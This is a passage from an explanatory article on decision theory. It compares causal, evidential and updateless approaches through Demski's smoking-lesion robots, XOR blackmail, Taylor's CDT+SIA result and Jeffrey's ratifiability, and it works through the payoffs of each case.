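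Smoke-lovers therefore smoke in large numbers. As they do, they leave the pool of abstainers, and abstaining becomes better news. The process stops when P(lover | abstain) has fallen to 0.9. If *p* is the rate at which smoke-lovers smoke, and the few exploring non-lovers are ignored, that condition is

n(1 − p) / (1 − np) = 0.9

which gives *p* = 10 − 9/*n*. For *n* = 0.95, the rate is about 0.53. Out of 1,000 robots, 500 of the 950 smoke-lovers smoke, and the other 450 abstain along with the 50 non-lovers. An abstainer has a 450/500 = 0.9 chance of being on the list, so abstaining scores −90. Smoking also scores −90, because a smoker is practically certain to be on it.

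| Share of smoke-lovers | Rate at which they smoke | P(lover given smoking) | P(lover given abstaining) | EDT score of either act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25ε | 0.2 | 0.1 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5ε | 0.6 | 0.5 | −50 |
| 0.8 | 2.25ε | 0.9 | 0.8 | −80 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | about 1 | 0.9 | −90 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | about 1 | 0.9 | −90 |

The commenter also ran a Python simulation, which gave the same smoking rates on both sides of 0.9. CDT smoke-lovers smoke at every share because smoking always scores 10 points more than abstaining for them.

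These figures also show that imperfect introspection is of little use until it is right at least nine times in ten. If half the population are smoke-lovers and each robot's epistemic module gets a signal about the robot's tastes that is right 80 per cent of the time, then 80 per cent of the robots whose signal reads "smoke-lover" are smoke-lovers. Their situation is the same as in a population with *n* = 0.8, so the smoke-lovers among them still smoke at a rate of only 2.25ε. With a signal that is right 95 per cent of the time, 53 per cent of the smoke-lovers who receive the correct signal smoke, and at 99 per cent, 91 per cent of them do. A robot that knows for certain that it is a smoke-lover scores smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100, so it smokes.

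### What abstaining costs

The hunter destroys the same robots whichever theory they follow. In the CDT population, the smoke-lovers smoke and end up with −90 each. In the EDT population with equal numbers of smoke-lovers and non-lovers, nearly all the smoke-lovers abstain and end up with −100 each, so abstaining loses them 10 points without saving them from the hunter. Non-lovers get about zero in both populations.

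The CDT agents end up better off, unlike in Newcomb's problem. An EDT robot can't complain that someone has rewarded the CDT agents for their theory, because the hunter's list depends on what the robots like, and he doesn't predict what they will do.

*Can you control the past?* (2021) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Someone who could practise Newcomb's problem with play money, as often as she liked, would find the opaque box full whenever she took it alone and empty whenever she took both. She would come to feel that she could decide what was in it, and the essay counts this in favour of taking one box. It also suggests that the correlation in the smoking lesion problem might not hold if people could experiment as freely.

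With Demski's robots, the correlation between smoking and being on the list would clearly disappear if a robot could replay its life, smoking in some runs and abstaining in others. A smoke-lover would meet the hunter every time, whether or not it smoked. Smoking is evidence of being on the list only because robots with different utility functions reach different scores. If a robot smokes or abstains for an unrelated reason, such as a coin toss, its act is no evidence of whether it is on the list.

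*Can you control the past?* accepts the robots as an example of EDT going wrong. It also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano doesn't consider this an objection to EDT, because any decision procedure can produce a choice that looks bad if the agent is missing a critical fact. The essay questions this reply, since an agent ought to be able to avoid this sort of mistake even if it is uncertain about parts of its own psychology.

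Christiano's reply also doesn't explain why the CDT robots smoke even though they are missing the same fact. The EDT robots lose their 10 points only if they are ignorant of their utility function and also treat smoking as bad news that they can avoid by abstaining. But this comparison uses a single table of payoffs, and on some others the same ignorance hurts the CDT robot more.

### A bad design and what it might stand for

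Demski admits that this is a bad way to build an agent. An engineer could let the epistemic module read the utility function. Demski would have preferred an example that did not depend on an obvious design flaw, but he didn't have one.

He nevertheless thinks the design is a realistic extrapolation from the AI systems of the time, and not an especially bad model of one way that humans are ignorant of their own values. For example, a student might refuse a trashy novel she would enjoy because picking it up would suggest that she isn't cut out to be a scholar, even though reading it would do her no harm and refusing it won't make her more scholarly.

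People have feelings about what they want, so they are rarely as ignorant of their own preferences as the robots are. But those feelings can mislead, and a robot with a signal that was right 80 per cent of the time smoked barely more than a robot with no signal. The model's result therefore doesn't depend on total ignorance, at least with these payoffs.

Demski mainly wanted to show what can happen when an agent's beliefs leave out an important input to its decision, and he used the utility function as a toy example. He leaves open how far the result extends to other kinds of self-ignorance. If the result depends on the details of his model, as it may, the remedy is to build agents that know their utility functions, without adopting CDT. But if some kinds of self-ignorance have the same effect and are harder to avoid, the case for CDT is stronger.

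*Smoking Lesion Steelman* suggests it may be possible to prove formally that CDT does better than EDT whenever an EDT agent can't condition on all the inputs to its decision. Demski thinks such a proof might even persuade an EDT agent, which would then have to accept by its own standards that it should stop treating some of its acts as evidence. He doesn't expect the updateless approach to help the EDT robots, because they already know too little about themselves, and deciding with even less knowledge wouldn't fix that.

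## Does choosing a policy in advance remove the difference?

Choosing a policy in advance makes CDT and EDT agree in only some problems. If the agent's choice becomes evidence about a hidden variable only after the agent has observed something, choosing before the observation removes the disagreement. If the hidden variable influences the choice, as it does with Demski's robots, choosing earlier doesn't help, because the variable influences the earlier choice too.

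### Dai's updateless program

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a program that has access to its own source code, S, and must choose an output Y for its input X. The input contains all of the program's memories and sensory data, so it includes everything an ordinary agent would update on. The utility function is in the source code rather than the input. The source code also contains a list of "world programs", each describing a way the universe might be. Some world programs call S as a subroutine, which is how the agent is represented in its own model of the world.

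An execution history is a complete run of a world program, and the utility function assigns a number to every combination of histories. For each possible output, a component that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" supplies probabilities for these combinations. The program S then returns the output with the highest expected utility. S never rules out a world for conflicting with its input, X. If a world never calls S with input X and doesn't depend on what S returns for X, it adds the same amount to every output's expected utility and so doesn't affect the choice.

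Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. An ordinary agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying. Dai's program still counts the tails world, so it scores paying at 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 and refusing at zero. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents both refuse when Omega asks, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. The two theories therefore agree with each other both before the toss and when Omega asks, and choosing in advance changes the advice of both from refusing to paying.

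An updateless program can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, balls are drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and the program has to give the probability that each ball will be red. It scores higher when its probabilities are more accurate. The best rule is to answer with the share of red balls among those that remain, which is the same answer Bayesian updating gives. The rule uses the history of draws, while the program's probabilities for the possible worlds stay fixed.

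McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of two versions. The original, UDT1, chooses an output only for the input it has received. This can fail when copies of the program with different inputs need to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, the other sees the number 2, and they win only if they press different buttons. Neither copy can tell which button is better without knowing what the other will do. In 2010 Dai proposed UDT1.1, which compares whole rules from inputs to outputs. The score of a rule *f* is

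EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

Here *E* is a combination of execution histories, and M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to *E* if the program follows *f*. UDT1.1 finds the best rule, or policy, before it reads its input, then looks up the output for that input. In the example, both copies run the same program and settle on the same policy, such as "left button on 1, right button on 2".

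### Conditional or counterfactual?

The phrase "if the program follows *f*" can be read evidentially, which makes M(f, E) equal to P(E | f), or causally, which makes it P(E | do(f)). McAllister notes that Dai does not explain precisely how the mathematical intuition works. For counterfactual mugging, Dai only needs to assume that choosing to pay makes Omega more likely to predict payment, and both readings allow that.

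Dai's formulation therefore leaves open whether to use updateless CDT or updateless EDT. Demski thinks the mathematical intuition involves some kind of logical counterfactual, but he uses "updateless" more broadly to compare the two.

The screening-off result implies that the two agree if the agent knows everything that influences its choice of policy. Dai's program comes close to this because it can read its own code, which contains its utility function, although it still has to calculate its own output. Unlike Demski's robots, it would know whether it loved smoking.

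### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a problem in which choosing in advance does repair EDT. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

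- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay.

("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) The agent learns all this from the letter and knows that the predictor never lies. For simplicity, Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that the predictor never makes a mistake.

An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, but if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying won't affect whether she has termites.

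Yudkowsky and Soares leave the probability of termites open. If it is 1 per cent, the two policies have these costs:

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes, $1,000 | No letter, $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, $0 | Letter comes, $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The policy of paying costs $990 more on average and never saves the house. It only affects how often the letter comes, which is 99 per cent of the time for an agent who pays and 1 per cent for one who refuses. An updateless EDT agent therefore refuses, as does an updateless CDT agent, which calculates the same averages.

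They agree because the choice of policy is no evidence about termites before the letter arrives: their probability is 1 per cent under either policy. But the letter is an effect of both the state of the house and the predicted response, and observing a common effect can make unrelated causes evidence about each other. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but someone who finds the lawn wet and the sprinkler off will conclude that it rained. Similarly, once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house is sound. An updateless agent scores her policies without conditioning on the letter, so she never counts that evidence in favour of paying.

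The result is much the same with a less accurate predictor. Suppose the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, whatever the agent's policy and whether or not there are termites. Once the letter has arrived, an EDT agent expects to lose about $1,530 if she pays and about $161,000 if she refuses, so she still pays. But a policy of paying costs $10,941 on average, compared with $10,000 for a policy of refusing.

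The tickle defence does not help here. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an EDT agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge, and even if she already knows she will pay. The letter connects termites to the payment itself, whatever desire motivates it. The screening-off result still stands, because the predictor anticipates the output of the agent's decision procedure, and she can know all her desires without yet knowing that output. They conclude that a good enough predictor can reliably take money from an EDT agent by sending her carefully designed good news.

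For some time, Demski considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. He dropped it because he wanted agents to be updateless anyway, and updateless EDT also refuses to pay. He found it plausible that every problem that seems to need causal reasoning is really one where the agent should choose from an earlier point of view. If so, updateless EDT would be the theory to aim for. He offered the smoking robots as a counterexample.

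### Why ignoring observations does not help the robots

Demski's robots never observe anything that bears on the decision, so their only policies are "smoke" and "abstain", and their beliefs don't change. They also have their utility functions from the start. An updateless EDT smoke-lover therefore makes the same calculation as an ordinary one and still hardly ever smokes.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* says that there isn't "any more-ignorant position" for the robot to back off to, or at least no helpful one. In XOR blackmail, the agent could back off to the beliefs she held before the letter arrived. But the robot's utility function links its smoking to the hunter's list, and that function influences the robot before it observes anything.

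Letting the policy depend on the robot's type gives four policies, but it doesn't help either, as long as the robot scores them with the utility function it already has. The first two columns of scores below use a single utility function for both types, while the last uses each type's own. The probability of being a smoke-lover is 0.5 in all three columns.

| Policy | Smoke-lover's utilities | Non-lover's utilities | Each type's own utilities, averaged |
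|---|---|---|---|
| Only smoke-lovers smoke | −45 | −50.5 | −45 |
| All smoke | −40 | −51 | −45.5 |
| None smoke | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Only non-lovers smoke | −45 | −50.5 | −50.5 |

Since each robot can use only its own utility function, a smoke-lover prefers "all smoke" and a non-lover prefers "none smoke". The choice of policy therefore reveals the robot's type, just as the choice of an act did. An updateless CDT smoke-lover ignores this evidence and chooses "all smoke". An updateless EDT smoke-lover hardly ever chooses "all smoke", because that choice is bad news, as smoking was before.

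On this way of scoring policies, then, Demski is right. Updatelessness leaves both the disagreement and the EDT robots' mistake where they were.

### Treating the utility function as an observation

A robot could choose its policy from a more ignorant position than the one Demski considers, as if it did not yet have a utility function and would only later observe which one it had. It would then have to score a policy by what both types of robot get from it, each according to its own utilities. Demski's post doesn't work this out, but his payoffs are enough to calculate the last column of the table.

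If only smoke-lovers smoke, a smoke-lover gets −90 and a non-lover gets 0, for an average of −45. If all the robots smoke, the non-lovers get −1 because they pay for tobacco they don't enjoy, and the average is −45.5. If none smoke, the smoke-lovers get −100 and the non-lovers get 0, for an average of −50. If only non-lovers smoke, the smoke-lovers get −100 and the non-lovers get −1, for an average of −50.5.

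Both types now make the same calculation from the same beliefs, so both choose the same policy. The choice is no longer evidence about the robot's type, and the probability of being a smoke-lover is 0.5 given any of the four policies. Updateless CDT and updateless EDT therefore agree on the score of every policy, and both select "only smoke-lovers smoke". The smoke-lovers get −90 instead of −100.

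A smoke-lover that follows this policy can infer from its own smoking that it is on the list. An ordinary EDT robot would treat that as a reason to abstain. The updateless robot smokes anyway, for the same reason that an updateless agent leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees two full boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem.

A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* suggested a related change for agents that choose acts instead of policies. The agent would calculate each possible type's payoff with that type's own utility function. Both types would then score smoking at −45.5 and abstaining at −50, so all the robots would smoke, including those that don't enjoy it. A policy can do slightly better because it can give the two types different instructions.

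One problem with averaging is that it puts the two utility functions on a single scale. Doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change any choice it makes on its own, so we can't infer the correct scale from its behaviour. In the hunter's case, the best policy is the same on any scale, because smoke-lovers gain by smoking, non-lovers gain by abstaining, and neither type's act affects the other. When the types' interests conflict, the best policy can depend on the scale.

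Suppose, for instance, that there is no hunter, but that when smoke-lovers smoke, the fumes lower every robot's utility by 6. Each smoke-lover then gains 10 − 6 = 4 and each non-lover loses 6, for an average of −1, so the best policy forbids smoking. Doubling the smoke-lovers' utilities doesn't change how any robot would behave on its own, but the smoke-lovers now gain 8 while the non-lovers still lose 6. The average becomes +1, so the best policy allows smoking.

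The other difficulty is that the robot must act on a score that isn't its own. Judged by its own utilities, a smoke-lover prefers "all smoke" and a non-lover prefers "none smoke", so neither has a reason of its own to maximize the average. I think a designer could reasonably make a robot that doesn't know what it values give weight to both possibilities. But Demski's robots already have decision modules that each use one utility function, and making them maximize the average would amount to replacing those functions.

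A program's designer might accept the average. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggested that a program should do what its creator would want, by returning the output that the creator would have entered for its input in a giant lookup table. A designer who cared equally about both types of robot would enter "smoke" for smoke-lovers and "abstain" for non-lovers, and the designer's utility function would also determine how to compare the two types. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory, and it does leave that comparison to the designer.

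*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes updateless choices as something like cooperating with one's past self. The description fits XOR blackmail, where the agent had the same values before the letter arrived and would have wanted to refuse. But a smoke-lover has loved smoking for as long as it has existed, so it has no past self that would have wanted it to maximize the average.

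### A policy that consults the utility function

One commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* thought that the robots could avoid the problem without taking an average. The commenter agreed with Demski about policies that are self-sufficient programs, but suggested that a robot might instead adopt a program that can query a "utility estimator", the part of the robot that estimates how much it values each outcome. According to the commenter, there would then be an equilibrium in which both types turn themselves into CDT agents. The smoke-lovers would smoke, the non-lovers would abstain, and neither would need to know its type when adopting the program.

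The commenter acknowledged that there are also worse equilibria, in which non-lovers remain EDT agents and smoke-lovers choose between the theories at random. The commenter attributed these to a peculiarity of the example. Smoke-lovers can gain by leaving EDT, but the commenter thought that leaving would make no difference at all to non-lovers.

A reply pointed out that non-lovers would expect to lose, because they don't know that they are non-lovers. A non-lover thinks that a CDT successor with access to its true utility function might love smoking, and it evaluates that possibility with its own utilities, which assign smoking a negative value.

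Adopting the program has the same results as the policy "only smoke-lovers smoke". In the table, a non-lover scores that policy at −50.5 and "none smoke" at −50. It refuses the program because it would expect to lose 0.5, from a 50 per cent chance of losing 1 on unwanted tobacco. A smoke-lover scores the same policies at −45 and −50, so it would adopt the program if doing so were not evidence about its type. But adoption is evidence that an agent is a smoke-lover, because only smoke-lovers have a reason to adopt the program.

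If *r* is the probability of being a smoke-lover given adoption, a smoke-lover scores adoption at −90*r*, which falls to −50 when *r* is 5/9. This happens when smoke-lovers adopt the program only 1.25 times as often as non-lovers adopt it through exploration. Beyond that rate, smoke-lovers have nothing to gain from adopting it. Choosing the program has become evidence of being a smoke-lover, as smoking was before.

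The reply also discussed a non-lover that builds a CDT successor and writes a dislike of smoking into it by hand. This would spare the non-lover the risk of a successor that smokes. But writing in that utility function would be evidence of what the robot values, which would probably cancel any reason to switch to CDT. Smoke-lovers would also have a motive to write in the same dislike, because doing so would be good news for them. Letting the program switch between the estimator and a handwritten utility function seemed no better, since any useful choice would again reveal too much about the robot's motives.

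The first commenter accepted the objection and called the setting "quite confusing". Access to the utility function does not solve the problem if the robots rely on their different utility functions to decide whether to use that access. The averaged score works because both types of robot make that decision the same way.

### When CDT can reproduce an updateless policy

Updateless policies and CDT are closely related in problems where nothing hidden influences the choice of policy. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* studies an agent that repeatedly observes and acts without remembering its earlier observations. Its policy gives the probability of each act for each observation. The environment moves from state to state until it reaches a final state, whose utility is the agent's payoff. "Cartesian" refers to the sharp boundary between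 agent and environment. If a predictor simulates the agent, the simulation has to appear as a separate copy with the same policy.

An agent in such an environment may not know which state it is in, because several states can produce the same observation. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the agent weights each of those states by the number of times it expects to be in that state. Taylor proves that the policy with the highest expected utility in advance is always one that a CDT agent with these probabilities could follow.

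The proof works by changing the policy slightly, so that after a certain observation the agent takes one act a little more often and another a little less often. The effect on expected utility is a sum over the states that produce the observation. Each state contributes the expected number of visits to it, multiplied by the difference in value between the two acts there. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the comparison a CDT agent makes with SIA probabilities. If the CDT agent would prefer to switch, the small change would raise expected utility, so the original policy can't have been the best.

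*CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) applies Taylor's framework to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box contains $100, and the large one contains either $1,000 or nothing. Omega first simulates the agent facing two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent also finds both boxes full. Otherwise the real agent finds the large box empty.

Suppose a CDT agent's policy is to take only the large box when both are full, and that only the real agent's money counts. Two copies see full boxes, one simulated and one real, so the agent's SIA probability of being either is 0.5. Keeping to the policy yields $1,000 whichever copy it is. Taking both boxes would yield $1,100 if the agent is real, but if it is the simulation, the real agent would find the large box empty and get only $100. The expected payoff from taking both is therefore $600, so the agent takes only the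 large box. It has updated on seeing the full boxes but still does what an updateless agent does, because it considers that it might be the simulation.

Taylor points out that the converse of her result is false, since a policy that CDT can follow need not be the best one. In an example from the comments on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a driver's route has two intersections that look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Exiting at the first is worth 1, exiting at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2.

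The best policy is to keep driving. But suppose the driver's policy is to exit. He then knows he is at the first intersection, because he never reaches the second. If he drove on just this once, he would exit at the second intersection, as his policy requires, and get 0 instead of the 1 he gets by exiting now. CDT gives him no reason to change, so he exits and misses the better result he would get by driving on at both intersections.

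EDT does better here. Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on Taylor's post, derived a similar result for EDT with the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which divides the probability of each possible history equally among the agent's appearances in it. An EDT driver takes his choice as evidence of what he does at both intersections, so he compares 1 for exiting with 2 for driving on. Dai pointed out that even this version of EDT can't coordinate copies of an agent that make different observations. An agent may need to compare whole policies to do that, as UDT1.1 does.

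Taylor's framework can represent the smoking robots only if the robot's type is part of the environment's state. If the robot can observe its type before it acts, the best policy is "only smoke-lovers smoke", and a CDT agent would follow it. But the environment has a single utility function, which has to score the outcomes for both types on one scale, as the averaged score does. The framework therefore cannot represent Demski's original robots, which choose different policies because they have different utility functions.

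## Which theory is at fault when the utility function is hidden?

In Demski's original example, the EDT smoke-lovers do 10 points worse than the CDT smoke-lovers. A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* showed that this depends on the payoffs. The commenter kept the hunter, the robots and their lack of self-knowledge, but changed the value of smoking so that the CDT smoke-lovers do 10 points worse.

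### The reversed payoffs

The robots in the reversed case don't care whether the hunter destroys them. A smoke-lover gets 10 points of pleasure from smoking but later loses 100 to the illness it causes. If the hunter arrives before the illness, the robot gets the pleasure without the loss. A non-lover gets no pleasure from smoking. Demski later called this the "suicidal" smoking lesion.

| Robot and act | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
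|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Non-lover smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Non-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |

(A reply to the comment pointed out that a non-lover should score 0, not −100, for smoking just before its destruction, since it would escape the illness too. It would still gain nothing by smoking.)

The hunter still destroys every smoke-lover and nobody else, so a smoke-lover that smokes always ends up with +10. But with equal numbers of the two types, a CDT smoke-lover puts its chance of being on the list at 0.5. It scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstaining at 0, so it abstains. It would do the same in any population with fewer than 90 per cent smoke-lovers. Even at 99 per cent, it would abstain if a worse illness changed the −90 to −1,000.

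An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers have a motive to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover, and the hunter will come before the illness does. It scores smoking at about +10 and smokes.

In both cases, smoking is evidence that the robot is on the list. In the original case, this evidence is irrelevant to the choice, because smoking is better by 10 whether or not the robot is on the list. In the reversed case, whether smoking is worthwhile depends entirely on the list, and CDT ignores the only evidence the robot has about whether it is on it.

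However, the EDT robots' success is less secure than the comment suggests. If *q* is the probability of being a smoke-lover given smoking, an EDT smoke-lover scores smoking at 100*q* − 90, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.9. Suppose the robots explore at a rate of 0.01. If all the smoke-lovers smoke except when they explore, *q* is 0.99 and smoking scores +9, so they keep smoking. But if every robot abstains except when it explores, *q* is 0.5 and smoking scores −40, so they keep abstaining. Smoke-lovers would have to smoke more than nine times as often as non-lovers for smoking to score above zero. EDT therefore allows two stable patterns of behaviour, and in one of them the robots do no better than CDT robots.

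Demski nevertheless found the comment convincing, and for a while he almost gave up on CDT. He also thought of a more everyday example, in which an absent-minded football fan can never remember which team is her favourite. She loves owning her team's merchandise and hates owning any other team's, but she knows that when she buys something on impulse, it is nearly always her team's. She is looking at a shelf of mugs.

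Suppose there are four teams, the right mug is worth +10, a wrong one is worth −10, and her impulse purchases are right 95 per cent of the time. Under CDT, each mug has a one-in-four chance of being the right one, so its expected utility is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 and she buys nothing. Under EDT, whichever mug she picks has a 95 per cent chance of being the right one, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = +9 and she buys it.

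A fan who calculates by EDT gives all four mugs the same score, so her bias towards the right mug needs some explanation. Demski answers that the fan's decision procedure adds a tiny amount to the score of anything associated with her favourite team. This breaks the tie in favour of the right mug but is far too small to make a CDT fan buy a mug that scores −5.

### The enchanted sword

Another commenter defended CDT by giving the reversed payoffs a different story. In a kingdom of good and evil people, nobody knows for certain which kind they are. If a good person takes an enchanted sword, it guides her to heroic deeds, which she values at +10. If an evil person takes it, it makes him itch horribly for the rest of his life, which everyone values at −100. A good person would score taking the sword at +10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil, exactly as a smoke-lover scores smoking.

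Suppose a woman in this kingdom is good but cannot tell that she is. If half the population is evil, it seems sensible for her to leave the sword alone, as CDT advises. Yet it seems wrong for the smoke-lover to abstain. The commenter explained this by saying that a real person would notice a warm feeling when she imagined having the sword. Evil people would not have that feeling, so she could take it as a sign that she is good. But the problem gives the agent no such feeling. The commenter thought the case for leaving the sword was strong in a society where people were so bad at introspection that they could learn about their motives only from their actions.

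Demski called this an excellent example, and it does explain why the reversed case seems worse for CDT than it is. We naturally want the robot to smoke because we know it is a smoke-lover, but the robot doesn't know that it is. The difficulty is that the reply allows people to learn from what they actually do, so either decision seems sensible to the person who has made it. If only good people ever decide to take the sword, a woman who has decided to take it has some evidence that it is safe, while one who has decided to leave it has no such evidence and is right to leave it.

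### Two types and one utility function

The commenter who reversed the payoffs blamed the way the robots calculate expected utility, and did not want to replace CDT with EDT. When a smoke-lover assigns probabilities, it allows for the possibility that it is a non-lover, but it still values that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. In the original case, for example, it counts 10 points of pleasure from smoking even when it supposes that it is a robot that doesn't enjoy smoking.

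The commenter's corrected formula matches each type's probability with that type's own utility function. With S₁ for being a smoke-lover and S₂ for being a non-lover, and U₁ and U₂ for their utility functions, the score of an act *a* is

P(S₁ | a) · E[U₁ | S₁, a] + P(S₂ | a) · E[U₂ | S₂, a]

As with the averaged score for policies, both types now make the same choice, so P(S₁ | a) equals P(S₁) and CDT and EDT agree.

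In the original case, this formula makes every robot smoke, as the previous section calculated. In the reversed case, smoking scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 and abstaining scores 0, so every robot abstains. A smoke-lover that follows the corrected formula does what a CDT smoke-lover does in both cases. This is hard to reconcile with the comment, which counted abstaining in the reversed case as CDT's mistake. If the formula is right, a robot that doesn't know its type should abstain in that case, as the sword example suggests.

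As in the original case, the policy "only smoke-lovers smoke" does better than having both types act the same way. Its average payoff in the reversed case is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5, compared with 0 if none smoke and −45 if all smoke.

### The gain rule

Demski looked for a rule that would keep the robot's own utility function and still handle both cases. He wanted the robot to use what its act reveals, as EDT does, without treating the act as a way to change what it reveals. His first attempt works for choices between two acts. The "gain" of an act *a* is

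Gain(a) = E[U | a] − E[U | a, do(the other act)]

The first term is the ordinary EDT score. The second term keeps the probabilities given *a* but replaces *a* with the other act by intervention. For example, the gain of smoking is how much better smoking is than abstaining for a robot with a smoker's beliefs. The robot performs the act with the higher gain.

This works in the original case. Given any fixed opinion about the list, a smoke-lover does 10 points better by smoking, so its gain is +10 from smoking and −10 from abstaining, and it smokes. A non-lover's gain is −1 from smoking and +1 from abstaining, so it abstains.

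Demski at first thought that the rule would also make smoke-lovers smoke in the reversed case, but the commenter corrected his arithmetic. If smoking proves that the robot is a smoke-lover, the gain of smoking is 10 − 0 = +10. With *p* for the probability of being a smoke-lover given abstaining, the gain of abstaining is

0 − [10p − 90(1 − p)] = 90 − 100p

This exceeds 10 whenever *p* is below 0.8. With equal numbers of the two types, *p* is at most 0.5 if smoke-lovers smoke at least as often as non-lovers. The gain from abstaining is then at least 40, so the smoke-lover abstains.

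The problem is that the rule compares numbers based on different beliefs. A robot that abstains is unsure of its type, so smoking looks very dangerous to it, and the rule gives abstaining credit for avoiding that danger. A robot that smokes sees no such danger. The commenter also noted that the rule resembles the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's "benchmark theory", and suspected that such a theory could lead an agent to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Demski accepted that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

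### Choices that survive being known

In a follow-up post, Demski replaced the comparison of gains with a condition that a choice has to meet by itself. Suppose the agent learns that it has chosen *a\**, updates its beliefs on that as evidence, and then compares all its acts causally. The choice is stable if *a\** still comes out best (or ties for best):

E[U | chose a\*, do(a\*)] ≥ E[U | chose a\*, do(a)] for every act a

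The idea came from correlated equilibria in game theory. In one version, each player receives advice from an outside source on which act to take, and the arrangement is an equilibrium if every player still wants to follow the advice after hearing it.

The table below shows the condition's results for a smoke-lover. It assumes that only smoke-lovers choose to smoke, and that a robot that chooses to abstain is equally likely to be either type.

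| Case | Act it has chosen | P(lover) | Smoking scores | Abstaining scores | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Smoke | 1 | −90 | −100 | Yes |
| Original | Abstain | 0.5 | −40 | −50 | No |
| Reversed | Smoke | 1 | +10 | 0 | Yes |
| Reversed | Abstain | 0.5 | −40 | 0 | Yes |

In the original case, smoking is the smoke-lover's only stable choice, because it is better by 10 at any probability. For non-lovers, abstaining is the only stable choice in both cases, so the rule corrects EDT's mistake without making them smoke. In the reversed case, a smoke-lover that has chosen to smoke knows that the hunter is coming and is content with its choice. But a smoke-lover that has chosen to abstain doesn't know its type and is also content with its choice.

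Demski later recognized this condition as ratifiability, which Jeffrey had introduced in *The Logic of Decision* because he was unhappy that EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey proposed that a rational agent should make only choices it would still prefer after learning it was about to make them. Taking one box fails this test, because an agent who learns that it is about to take one box becomes confident that the million is there but would still get $1,000 more by taking both.

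Brian Skyrms later examined Jeffrey's requirement in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. According to Demski, Skyrms showed that on a reasonable interpretation, perhaps the only one, the requirement makes EDT select the acts CDT ranks best, provided that CDT's probabilities already account for which act the agent will select. The requirement can therefore amend either theory. It lets a CDT agent use the evidence in its choice and stops an EDT agent from choosing acts for the sake of good news.

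### Choosing among stable choices

A rule that permits both acts doesn't tell the smoke-lover in the reversed case what to do. The football fan has five stable choices, which are the four mugs and buying nothing. Once she has picked a mug, she is 95 per cent sure that it is the right one and doesn't want to exchange it, but if she has decided to buy nothing, she still scores every mug at −5. She ends up with the right mug only if something steers her towards it, and Demski had to assume that something does.

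An obvious tiebreaker is to pick the stable choice with the highest expected utility, but Demski found that this can bring back EDT's mistake. In the reversed case, the tiebreaker picks smoking, because smoking is worth +10 to a robot that has chosen it and abstaining is worth 0. Now suppose smoke-lovers also hate being smoke-lovers, so that being one subtracts 1,000 points whatever the robot does. The same choices remain stable, because the penalty is the same for both acts. A robot that has chosen to smoke now expects 10 − 1,000 = −990. A robot that has chosen to abstain thinks there is only an even chance that it is a smoke-lover, so it expects −500. The tiebreaker therefore picks abstaining, even though abstaining doesn't change whether the robot is a smoke-lover.

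The robot could instead compare the stable choices causally, using the beliefs it had before choosing. The 1,000 points then count equally against both acts, so they don't affect the comparison. But those earlier beliefs put the chance of being a smoke-lover at 0.5, so smoking scores 40 points below abstaining and the robot abstains, as CDT originally recommended. If the robot also took account of which stable choice it was going to make, each would again look best when the robot expected to make it. Comparing gains doesn't help either, since smoking gains 10 and abstaining gains 40.

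Demski concluded that there was apparently no good answer to how an agent should choose among stable choices, except that this is the original problem of choosing an act again. He still ended up much closer to CDT than he had expected. The desired act is among the stable choices in all his examples, so a CDT agent that knows its own act before it decides can get them right if it happens to start with the right belief about what it will do. This is a fairly weak defence of CDT, because the robot that abstains in the reversed case also knows what it will do, and this knowledge keeps it abstaining.

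### A gene for liking sea urchin ice cream

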